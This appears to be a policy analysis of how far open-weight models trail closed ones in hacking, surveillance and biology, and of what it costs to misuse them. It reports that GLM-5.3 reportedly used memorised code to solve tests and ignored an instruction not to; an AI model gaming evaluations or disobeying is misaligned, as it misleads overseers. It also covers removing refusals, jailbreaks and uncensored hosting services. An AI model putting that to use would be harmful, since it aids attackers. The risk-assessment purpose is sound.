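Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the strongest open-weight hacking model within weeks. UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly in July 2026 and found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four closed models had already completed it, the best in six or seven runs out of ten. Ten runs are too few to estimate Kimi K3's true success rate precisely, and it could be below 1% or above 40%, but the one success shows that a downloadable model could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself.

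The same testers gave Kimi K3 all 41 tasks in ExploitBench, a set of Chrome flaws. CAISI had taken its ten exploit-building tasks for GLM-5.2 from the same set. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, starting with crashing the program, then reading and writing its memory, and finally full code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

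All of Kimi K3's credit came from the earlier stages. It achieved full code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. With so few tasks, Kimi K3's true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 7%. But for someone who needs a finished exploit, the improvement from 24% to 32% had little practical value, and Kimi K3 was no substitute for a closed model with its safeguards removed.

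### GLM-5.3

Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to later training. A model's score at release can therefore be a poor guide to what the same weights could do after further training.

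Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the UK's AISI, measured the improvement on ExploitBench in October (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16 per task, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for the closed Claude Opus 4.8. It achieved full code execution on seven of the 41 tasks, and on an eighth it gained control over which instruction the program would run next. GLM-5.2 reached neither stage on any task, and Opus 4.8 reached one of them once.

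CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic note. Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. Their central result, given by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, is that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. Mythos Preview dates from April, so on this measure the open model was less than five months behind.

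Anthropic is a competitor that restricts access to its own strongest hacking models, so it has an interest in showing that an open rival is dangerous. The Japanese institute has no such interest, and its tests confirm that GLM-5.3 can produce working exploits that earlier open models couldn't. The institute did not test Mythos Preview, so its results don't show whether GLM-5.3 equals it.

Other comparisons put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that combines several hacking tests. GLM-5.3 has the highest score of any open-weight model on the index, but the best closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier.

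Irregular, a security testing company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. The company had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of up to eight months. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

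These estimates of the lag can all be right. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work, so it may have caught up faster in writing exploits than in planning a long attack. An assessor should use the lag from the test closest to the misuse in question, or quote the full range of estimates if no test is close.

Blanco also reports an objection from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Looking for real attacks is a reasonable check on alarming test scores, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time.

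### Why the same model gets different scores

ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 vary a good deal between testers, even though the 41 flaws are the same.

| Tester | How the tester scored | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | Share of possible credit | 21.4% | Not yet released |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Share of possible credit | 24% | Not yet released |
| Z.ai, August 2026 | Developer's own test | No result | 54.4% |
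| CAISI, September 2026 | Best of three attempts | No result | About 61% |
| Japan's institute, original settings | One attempt | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | One attempt | 21.0% | 52.1% |

CAISI's September figure is the highest partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts. Retries help here as they do with refusals. A 20% chance of reaching a given stage in one attempt becomes 49% over three independent attempts. GLM-5.3's 61% is higher than the 57.2% CAISI gave Mythos Preview in July, but this doesn't show that the open model has overtaken Mythos Preview, because the July report gives the share of credit captured and doesn't mention taking the best of three.

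Anthropic's count of 50 in 410 excludes partial progress, so it looks very low beside a score of 52%. The number of attempts suggests ten tries at each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. If so, Anthropic's 12% agrees fairly well with the comparable Japanese result, which was full code execution on seven of 41 tasks, or 17%, with one attempt each.

Mythos Preview's success rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. Anthropic reports that it achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51%, when a success in either of two versions of the test counted. Counted by attempt, it succeeded in 56 of 410, or 14%. The first figure matters more to someone with time to retry, while the second matters to someone who pays for each attempt.

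The first Japanese run shows that a wrong setting can affect a score more than the scoring rule does. GLM-5.3 scored 3.8%, far below its predecessor. The institute read the logs and found that the model had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. It then changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 52.1%, though it couldn't tell how much each change had contributed. A tester who had stopped after the first run would have wrongly judged the model nearly harmless, so it is worth checking the logs before relying on an unexpectedly low score.

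Memorisation can raise a model's scores. In a separate Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, because the model could compare the altered program with the original. Turning off internet access doesn't prevent this. Irregular also told the model not to output memorised code, but it repeatedly did. ExploitBench has a similar weakness, since the flaws it uses are public and information about them may have been in a model's training data. The Japanese institute cautions that its results don't show whether GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws. The results also don't show that it can break into a real browser, which has further protections around the component tested.

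### Locating people and guiding drones

The lag in hacking doesn't carry over to other domains, and AISI warns against applying its results to them. There is much less evidence about those domains, and the most detailed comes from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which compares several Claude models with Kimi K3 and, on one task, GLM-5.2.

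| Task | Best closed model | Kimi K3 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out where a photo was taken (median error) | 37 km (Mythos Preview) | 385 km | 384 km |
| Working out where someone lives from a week of posts (median error) | 20.1 km (Mythos Preview) | 26.4 km | 31.3 km |
| Writing software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle (share of launches that hit) | 20% (Opus 5) | 1.6% | 0.7% |

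Kimi K3 was close to the best model at locating people from text, far behind at locating them from photographs, and almost useless at drone guidance. GLM-5.2's median error on the text task was 31.0 km, about the same as Sonnet 5's, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic suggested that many models now have the core skill, since their results on the text task were close, but acknowledged that its privacy restrictions may have held back the best ones.

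Models with similar median errors can still differ in the results that matter most to the person being located. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same median error on photographs, but Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of them within a kilometre and Sonnet 5 only 9.9%. Anthropic also compared the models with competitive players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street photographs, although the players saw different images. On median error, Kimi K3 fell between the expert and casual players, and Mythos Preview beat the best players.

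Anthropic also asked models to work out which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person. As in hacking, the results depended on difficulty. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best closed models on the easy and medium cases, but fell behind when the accounts contained more noise and their owners were more careful. It would therefore be a good substitute for a closed model mainly against people who take few precautions.

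In the drone test, Kimi K3 did best against a brightly coloured, parked vehicle, which it hit in 15% of launches, compared with 80% for Opus 5. None of the models consistently solved the settings with camouflage, decoys or evasion, and the test ran only in simulation. Anthropic competes with both Moonshot and Z.ai, although its results here make the open model look weak at the most alarming task.

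These results don't convert neatly into a gap in months. Anthropic ranks the open models by ability against its own, typically placing them between Sonnet and its Mythos-class models, and Kimi K3's place in that ranking differs from task to task.

### Biology and persuasion

AISI has published a figure for how far open models lag in hacking, but nobody has published a comparable one for current open models in biology. CAISI's test of sensitive biology questions doesn't measure this, because CAISI didn't check whether GLM-5.2's answers were right.

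General science scores are a weak replacement. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on a set of olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, against 83.0% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2's score shows extensive knowledge of textbook science, but not whether the model could help a novice through laboratory work, where people often fail on practical details that no textbook mentions.

OpenAI's August 2025 study of worst-case risks from gpt-oss comes closest to a direct comparison. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology, as a well-resourced misuser might. The fine-tuned model still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model released four months earlier, and only marginally above other open models. Open models therefore probably lagged closed ones in biology by more than four months at that time. Several generations of open models have been released since, so an assessor can't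 use that figure for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 and should record the current lag as unknown.

None of these assessments has even an old figure for persuasion. AISI's study covered only hacking, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 had no persuasion test, and Anthropic's covered surveillance and weapons. A high score in mathematics or hacking isn't a reasonable substitute, because persuasion depends on how people respond. To compare open and closed models, researchers would need to have them talk to similar groups of people and measure how far those people's opinions moved.

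### Models that run on one machine

The models with the best results are too large for a home computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre graphics processors. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion parameters, but eWeek gives 700 billion for its base model. At either size, GLM-5.3 is far too large for a single consumer graphics card, and so is Kimi K3. Anyone who can't run these models at home has to pay to rent hardware or use a host, and the provider may keep records.

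Models small enough to fit on one machine can still learn narrow attack skills. In *Hackphyr* (2024), Rigaki, Catania and Garcia fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model that runs on a single graphics card to attack a simulated network. It performed about as well as GPT-4, then 18 months old, and clearly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in complex scenarios it had not been trained on.

However, the simulation was much simpler than "The Last Ones". The model chose from a short list of actions, such as scanning the network or exploiting a service, and the software determined the outcome, so the model never had to write an exploit. The result shows that a small model can learn to plan an attack in a simplified setting, but not whether it could carry one out.

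The government tests of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 don't fill this gap, because they mostly cover the strongest open models. A lag of four to seven months therefore applies to people who can use data-centre hardware. The lag is certainly longer for people who run everything at home, but no one has measured it on the same tasks. An evaluator could measure it cheaply by running AISI's 70 short tasks on the best model that fits on one consumer card, and should do so before assuming that most of the small altered models on Hugging Face are dangerous or harmless.

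### The ceiling on free substitutes

There is no free substitute for abilities that the best open-weight model lacks. Z.ai's own tests show roughly where that limit was in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding known flaws and confirming that they were real, with 84.5% against 83.8%. But GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4% at turning flaws into working attacks, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. When Z.ai timed both models at developing attacks, Mythos 5 finished 181 tasks in two hours and GLM-5.3 finished 105. After six hours the totals were 247 and 130. The closed model gained more from the extra time, so the gap would probably be widest for a patient attacker with difficult targets.

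Anthropic gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos 5, so a person who needs its extra ability can't get it by downloading a more permissive model. Tamper resistance would therefore matter in an open-weight model as good as Mythos 5, but would add little to one that writes exploits no better than GLM-5.3 does.

The strongest open model also differs by task. GLM-5.3 is the strongest at exploits, but of the two open models Anthropic tested, Kimi K3 was better at locating people from their posts. In biology, nobody knows which open model is strongest. A developer who claims that a release adds nothing new should be able to name, for each dangerous task, an existing model that does it just as well.

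Each release can increase what the most capable open model can do, and the increase is permanent because nobody can recall published weights. In 2026 the strongest known open model for hacking was GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 by the end of August. On 2 October the Japanese institute reported, from tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 had already been available for about a month, and by 30 October the institute had published results that overturned its conclusion. Mistral released Large 4 on 29 October, and Moonshot had promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for early November. An assessor working in December therefore has at least two more models to test before judging what the strongest open model can do.

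## Pricing the use of an unsafeguarded model

Harmful help from an open-weight model is often cheap. For several hacking tasks that testers have priced, it costs less than $50. Most of that goes to running the model, because downloads are free and many models have no refusals to remove. The price is much higher for tasks at the limit of what open models can do, and for people who can't risk letting a hosting company see their requests.

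### The price as a formula

The assessor starts by choosing a domain, a level of capability and an amount of work, then lists every open-weight model that is good enough. The price is the lowest total cost among them:

price = minimum over adequate models of (A + R + n × U)

A is the cost of getting the model, R is the cost of removing any safeguards that block this kind of task, n is the number of tasks, and U is the average running cost per completed task. Failed attempts cost money too, so U is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If a model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, each completed task costs $50. A model that costs $20 per attempt but succeeds half the time is cheaper per completed task, at $40.

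A is close to zero. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which consists of 141 files according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). The files total roughly 750 gigabytes and take under two hours to download on a gigabit connection.

R depends on the task as well as the model. It is zero for a model that never learned to refuse, and for building exploits with GLM-5.2, which refuses most openly malicious questions but does not refuse that work. Getting past GLM-5.2's refusals may not cost money either. In June 2026 a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to do so with simple prompts (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

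When A and R are both near zero, the price is about n × U. GLM-5.2 costs about $6 for each short hacking task it reliably solves, so a hundred such tasks would cost around $600.

The formula covers only open models, but criminals also sell one another jailbreak prompts and stolen access to closed models. If these are cheaper for some tasks, the formula overestimates what someone has to pay to misuse a model.

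### Paying by the token

Hosted inference is usually the cheapest way to use a large model for a short time. AISI used the prices developers advertised in July 2026 to calculate the cost of its simulated network attacks, in which a model can use up to 100 million tokens. A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI didn't run the open models on their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed.

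AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In the other pair, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures are more useful than the price of a run because the user gets a finished result in every case. But the two pairs may have solved different tasks, so the figures don't show that DeepSeek V4-Pro is 20 times cheaper than GLM-5.2 for the same work.

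Multiplying the token count by the list price doesn't give these figures. Yicai's *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (2026) puts GLM-5.2's price at 8 yuan per million input tokens and 28 yuan per million output tokens, or about $1.10 and $4 at seven yuan to the dollar. AISI's run averaged only $0.46 per million tokens, probably because an agent resends most of its earlier conversation to the model at every step, and hosts usually charge much less for text they have already processed.

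Hosted prices can also go up. Yicai reports that in August DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's peak-hour output price from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. If its other charges rose in proportion, the $1.19 run would now cost about $5.40 at peak times. Z.ai charged the same for the stronger GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 when hosted access opened on 19 August (TMTPost, *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, 2026).

The price rises quickly with the difficulty of the task. Moonshot charges 100 yuan per million output tokens for Kimi K3, about 3.6 times GLM-5.2's price. If its other charges are higher by the same factor, a 100-million-token run costs roughly $160. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten runs, so a success costs about $1,600. With so few runs, the true figure could be as low as $400 or above $16,000.

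### What a host can see and stop

A host receives every request and sends back every answer, so it can log and filter them and ban users, much as the developer of a closed model can. Saxe argues that logging was a serious drawback for attackers who used closed models, because investigators could later learn their methods and targets. Attackers who run GLM-5.2 privately avoid that risk.

Little public evidence shows how far hosts of open models use these powers. Baptista and Chen cite critics who say that Z.ai's screening and monitoring of GLM-5.3 are harder to enforce once people can download the model. Other hosts seem to block very little in some domains, since three of the open models that RefusalBench tested through hosted services answered almost all of its plainly harmful biology requests. The hosts may still have logged those requests, but a refusal test can't detect logging.

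An assessor can measure a host's filtering by sending the same requests to the host and to a privately run copy of the model. If both use the same version of the weights, any extra refusals from the host probably come from its filters or system prompt. CAISI warned that testing Chinese models through hosted services could give different results from its own tests, especially on safeguards.

Bans are less effective for an open model because a banned user can go to another host. Axios reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Until the weights came out at the end of August, Z.ai could have cut off any user completely. Other companies can now run the model, although its model card lists Z.ai's own licence, which may restrict who can sell access. A host that bans a user therefore raises that user's price only to what the next host charges.

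### Renting or buying the hardware

Someone who wants to avoid a host needs a machine with enough memory to hold the weights:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often train models with two bytes per parameter and then publish a compressed version with one. Other people make smaller copies with about half a byte, though stronger compression can make a model less accurate. CAISI used the one-byte version of GLM-5.2 and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, so compressing to one byte seems to reduce capability only a little.

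| Model | Memory at one byte | Memory at half a byte | Hardware for the half-byte copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 8 GB | 4 GB | A laptop or ordinary graphics card |
| 35 billion parameters | 35 GB | 18 GB | One 24 GB consumer card |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 GB | 35 GB | Two 24 GB consumer cards |
| GLM-5.3 (753 billion, according to Yicai) | 753 GB | 377 GB | Three or four H200 chips |
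| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Two servers with eight H200 chips each |

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, so long tasks require a machine with more memory than the weights alone take up. An H200, one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 1,128 gigabytes. GLM-5.2's weights, stored at one byte each, take up about two-thirds of that, which is consistent with Saxe's estimate that the model can run privately on eight H200s.

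Renting is the practical choice for most people who need a model this large, and even CAISI ran its tests on rented cloud servers. Vonk reports figures from Anthropic that imply a price of about $2 an hour for one data-centre chip. At that rate, eight chips cost $16 an hour, or about $11,700 for a month of continuous use. Buying an eight-chip H200 server would cost roughly $350,000, estimated from 2025 prices, and would pay off only after about two and a half years of continuous use.

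A rented server gives the user more privacy than hosted inference, because the cloud company doesn't normally read what its customer sends to the model. But the company has the customer's payment and account details, and it can close the account if someone reports an attack.

For a smaller model, the main expense is the graphics card. NVIDIA launched its RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes of memory, at $1,599 in 2022 and its RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes, at $1,999 in 2025, though shop prices have often been higher. Electricity for a card running all day costs about $2, assuming it draws 450 watts and a kilowatt-hour costs 17 cents. Electricity is almost the only expense for a person who already owns a suitable card for games.

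A home card's speed depends mainly on how fast it can read its own memory, because it has to read the weights again for every new token:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the weights used for each token

An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so a 35-billion-parameter model stored in 18 gigabytes can generate at most about 55 tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, but generating a million tokens would take over five hours. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, so they run considerably faster.

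Starting a small model takes little skill, since free software automates most of the steps and the model card for GLM-5.3 lists several standard programs. Running a model across eight or more chips requires someone with experience managing servers.

Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. The comparison used general tests of knowledge and users' preferences, which don't measure how well a model run at home can hack. Still, if the trend has held, a home user can now run a model with roughly the general ability that the best closed models had in late 2025.

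### What removing refusals costs

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic spent about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, removing GLM-5.3's refusals, and estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Both figures work out to $2 per GPU-hour, so they appear to cover only computing, not the researchers' time.

Removal's share of the price depends on how much work the user has. At GLM-5.2's token prices, $4,400 would pay for about 96 runs of 100 million tokens, and $1,200 would pay for 26. On rented hardware, $4,400 would pay for eight chips for about eleven days. A person with one task would spend far more on removal than on running the model, but a group that used it every day would soon spend more on running it.

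Most people won't pay even the lower figure, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. If a thousand people use a copy that cost $4,400 to make, the average cost is $4.40 per person, though the person who made it usually pays all of it. Once a working altered copy is public, an assessor should therefore check that it is still as capable as the original and, if it is, set R at zero.

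Refusals can also raise the cost of running a model. Ordinary hosts mostly sell access to the developer's original model by the token, so anyone who needs an altered copy may have to rent whole chips by the hour. Vonk describes a session in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. This would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's token prices. Renting chips for eight hours would cost $16 if the model needs one chip and $128 if it needs eight.

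For a small amount of work with a large model, renting chips by the hour costs more than using a host, because the user pays for the chips even when they are idle. A host reduces idle time by serving many customers on the same chips. A model that never refused is therefore cheaper in two ways, since the user doesn't have to alter it and can use it through any ordinary host.

### Companies that sell altered models

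Companies now sell hosted access to altered models, which removes much of this extra expense. Saxe predicted in June 2026 that a criminal market would grow up around hosting open models. By the end of August, a start-up was doing something similar in public. According to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026), it had removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 and was offering the altered model for offensive hacking, security testing and tests of AI agents.

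The company still blocks some content, including sexual material involving children and text about self-harm. So even a business that advertises never refusing requests can keep a few safeguards on its own servers. The company could also log its customers' activity and ban some of them, although 商傳媒 doesn't report whether it does.

The commercial argument for releasing models with little safety training is that cautious closed models refuse legitimate security work, as Hugging Face's staff found. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objects that US companies are selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. 商傳媒 notes that the US government's voluntary framework for checking new models doesn't cover open ones, and that no federal policy requires developers to include particular safeguards.

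In the formula, such a service is another option with its own token price and no removal cost. The customer needs no hardware and little skill. An assessor can record the service's price and what it blocks without publishing its name.

### Prices by capability and domain

The table uses the cheapest suitable model for which there is some evidence. The hacking costs marked as measured come from AISI's July 2026 calculations at advertised prices or from the session Vonk describes. The rest are estimates.

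| Domain and capability | Open model | Removing safeguards | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: short tasks, near Opus 4.5's level | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0; repeat the few refused attempts | $0.28 per solved task (measured); about $1.30 at peak prices since August (estimate) |
| Hacking: short tasks, near Opus 4.6's level | GLM-5.2 | $0 | $6.12 per solved task (measured) |
| Hacking: part of a long network attack, as far as Opus 4.5 gets | GLM-5.2 | $0 | $46 per run (measured) |
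| Hacking: a complete attack on a small, undefended network | Kimi K3 | $0 | About $1,600 per success (estimate, very uncertain) |
| Hacking: a working exploit for a known browser flaw | GLM-5.3-Flash | Probably $0 (estimate) | $20.40 (measured in one successful session) |
| Hacking: openly malicious requests that GLM-5.3 refuses | Altered GLM-5.3 | $1,200 to $4,400 to make a copy; $0 to download one | About $16 an hour on eight rented chips (estimate) |
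| Hacking: exploit writing at Mythos 5's level | None known | Not applicable | No price yet |
| Biology: written answers to plainly harmful requests, accuracy unknown | DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B or Mistral Large 3 | $0 | Under one cent per answer (estimate) |
| Surveillance: estimating where someone lives from a week of posts | Kimi K3 | Unknown | Under $1 per person (estimate) |
| General writing and code on a home computer | Altered copy with about 35 billion parameters | $0 | About $2 a day, plus a card for around $2,000 (estimate) |
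| Persuasion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The biology estimate assumes a 2,000-token answer at DeepSeek V4-Pro's peak output price, which comes to about 0.8 cents. The surveillance estimate allows for tens of thousands of tokens at Kimi K3's price. Either estimate could be several times too high or too low without changing the conclusion that the model itself costs very little.

The $20.40 figure for a browser exploit is less reliable than it looks because it comes from one successful session directed by an Anthropic security researcher. In Anthropic's larger test, the full GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of attempts. If a user of the Flash version had the same success rate and paid $20.40 per attempt, a working exploit would cost about $170 on average.

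The row for Mythos 5 has no price because no open model is known to write exploits as well as it does. Someone could try to train GLM-5.3 to that level, but this would be a research project, and nobody has published what it would cost. The row will need a price as soon as a developer releases an open model that is good enough.

### How fast the price falls

Any such table soon goes out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004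 a question.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competition brings the price down. In a year, an ability that costs $46 a run today would cost about $3.50 at the average rate and about $10 at the 4.7-fold rate.

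Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI finding that token prices for a given level of performance may fall 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the performance level. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. An assessor who needs a forecast should give a range rather than rely on the 13-fold figure alone.

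These rates are also hard to apply to unsafeguarded models because both models in the GPQA example are closed. Roodman and Bye calculate a 725-fold fall in the price of a capability that OpenAI can still monitor and restrict. An unsafeguarded version has no price until an open model reaches the same level.

None of the five tests measures hacking or laboratory work. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell more slowly for games than for mathematics, which suggests that the rate could be quite different in an untested domain.

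The increases at DeepSeek and Moonshot don't contradict the general trend, because one company can charge more for a model while another offers the same ability for less. Open weights also limit how much a host can charge, because customers with enough work can rent chips and run the model themselves.

Investor subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices. A reader of the Epoch AI article pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so customers may be paying less than the service costs to provide. A misuser still pays the lower price today, but hosted prices could rise if the subsidies ended. That wouldn't affect people who run models on their own hardware.

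People who already own the hardware also benefit from better models without buying anything new. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen six times faster than the price of computing, so most of the improvement must come from something other than cheaper chips. A card bought this year will probably run a much more capable model next year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full data, so an assessor could replace the general rate of decline with the rate for the most similar test.

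### Costs that money doesn't measure

Money is probably not the main obstacle for attackers. A reader of Saxe's essay was surprised that attackers had not adopted DeepSeek's V4 models as widely as Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent, which costs far more to use. The reader suggested that large models are hard to deploy and that using them through a host is risky because of monitoring. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, something besides price must have influenced attackers' choice of model.

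Attackers' limited skill is probably part of the explanation. Jason Baker, the security consultant who described the Russian-language forums, also told Axios in June 2026 that much of the AI-written malware found in real use wasn't very good. He thought attackers' skill in using AI had not caught up with their wish to use it on a large scale. The GLM-5.3-Flash session, which took 20 minutes of a person's attention, suggests that better agents may since have reduced the skill needed. But that person was an expert who could recognise a promising result.

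Checking the work is expensive too. Another reader of the Epoch AI article argued that the cost of achieving a test score leaves out retries, supporting software and the person who approves the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. An attacker also has reason to pay for checking, because a failed exploit can alert the victim, though a criminal may care less about quality than a business does.

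Hosted inference is cheap but leaves a record with the host that could expose the user, while a private server costs more and leaves much less of a record. A teenager making abusive images of a classmate may not think about logs, but a state-backed group probably would, and could easily afford the hardware. The assessor should price the route that the expected misuser would choose, which may not be the cheapest.

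The model is a very small part of the cost of a biological attack. Even if an answer costs less than a cent, an attacker would still need materials, equipment, somewhere to work and practical laboratory skill, and suppliers may refuse or report a suspicious order. Fraud has few such obstacles, because much of the work is writing convincing messages, which a model can do directly.

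## Seeing whether users keep the less restricted version: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0

People don't always choose the cheapest unsafeguarded model, so an assessor also needs evidence of what they do when a more restricted model and a less restricted one are both available. The best-documented case is Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator that the British company Stability AI released in November 2022. The company had deliberately made it worse at producing sexual images, while version 1.5 remained free to download. People who customise such models overwhelmingly kept building on the older versions. But 2.0 also differed in several other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the restriction on sexual images.

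### Image generators and LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion turns a written prompt into a picture. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A second network then starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by those numbers, until a picture remains. The developer trains this second network on captioned images with noise added.

The developers took their images from LAION-5B, a list of almost six billion captioned web images that the German nonprofit LAION published in March 2022. The dataset contains adult, violent and sexual content, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*.

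The first public version of Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Runway, an American company that had helped to develop it, released version 1.5 that October. In the Hugging Face thread *Report : Legal issue(s)*, julien-c recorded that Stability AI had asked Hugging Face to take 1.5 down as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrawn the request. The developers had filtered the training data for the 1.x versions only lightly. They supplied a separate checker to block explicit pictures, but anyone running the model could switch it off.

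### The filter and the new text encoder in 2.0

Stability AI trained version 2.0 from scratch after removing sexual images from the data. It used a LAION classifier that scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, and set the cut-off at 0.1. Stability AI calls this "conservative" in the model card. The cut-off excludes any image rated even slightly likely to be sexual, which can include ordinary photographs of swimmers or dancers. Stability AI trained the model for 550,000 steps on images of 256 by 256 pixels and for another 850,000 at 512 by 512.

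Stability AI also replaced the text encoder. The 1.x versions used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on a private dataset. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained with Stability AI's support. In its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company credited OpenCLIP with making the pictures much better.

This second change stopped many artists' and celebrities' names from working in prompts. Users had often added the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, and found that 2.0 no longer imitated his style. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) reports that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said the company had not filtered out any artists. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes his explanation that OpenAI's data had "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not.

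### How 2.1 loosened the filter

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December 2022, thirteen days after 2.0. The company admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training data, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. It had therefore made the filter less aggressive, while still removing adult content.

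Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the new cut-off as 0.98, so the filter removed only images that the classifier rated almost certain to be unsafe. The 2.0 filter would have excluded a photograph with a score of 0.3, but the 2.1 filter would have allowed it.

The company added training with the looser filter instead of starting over. The 512-pixel model had 1.4 million steps with the strict filter and then 220,000 with the looser one, so the looser data made up about 14% of its training. For the 768-pixel model, the looser data accounted for 155,000 of 1.9 million steps, or 8%. The model card still lists the threshold as 0.1 in its general description of the training data and mentions the change to 0.98 only in the details of each version, so an assessor who read only the general description would record the wrong filter.

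### Stability AI's reasons and the users' reaction

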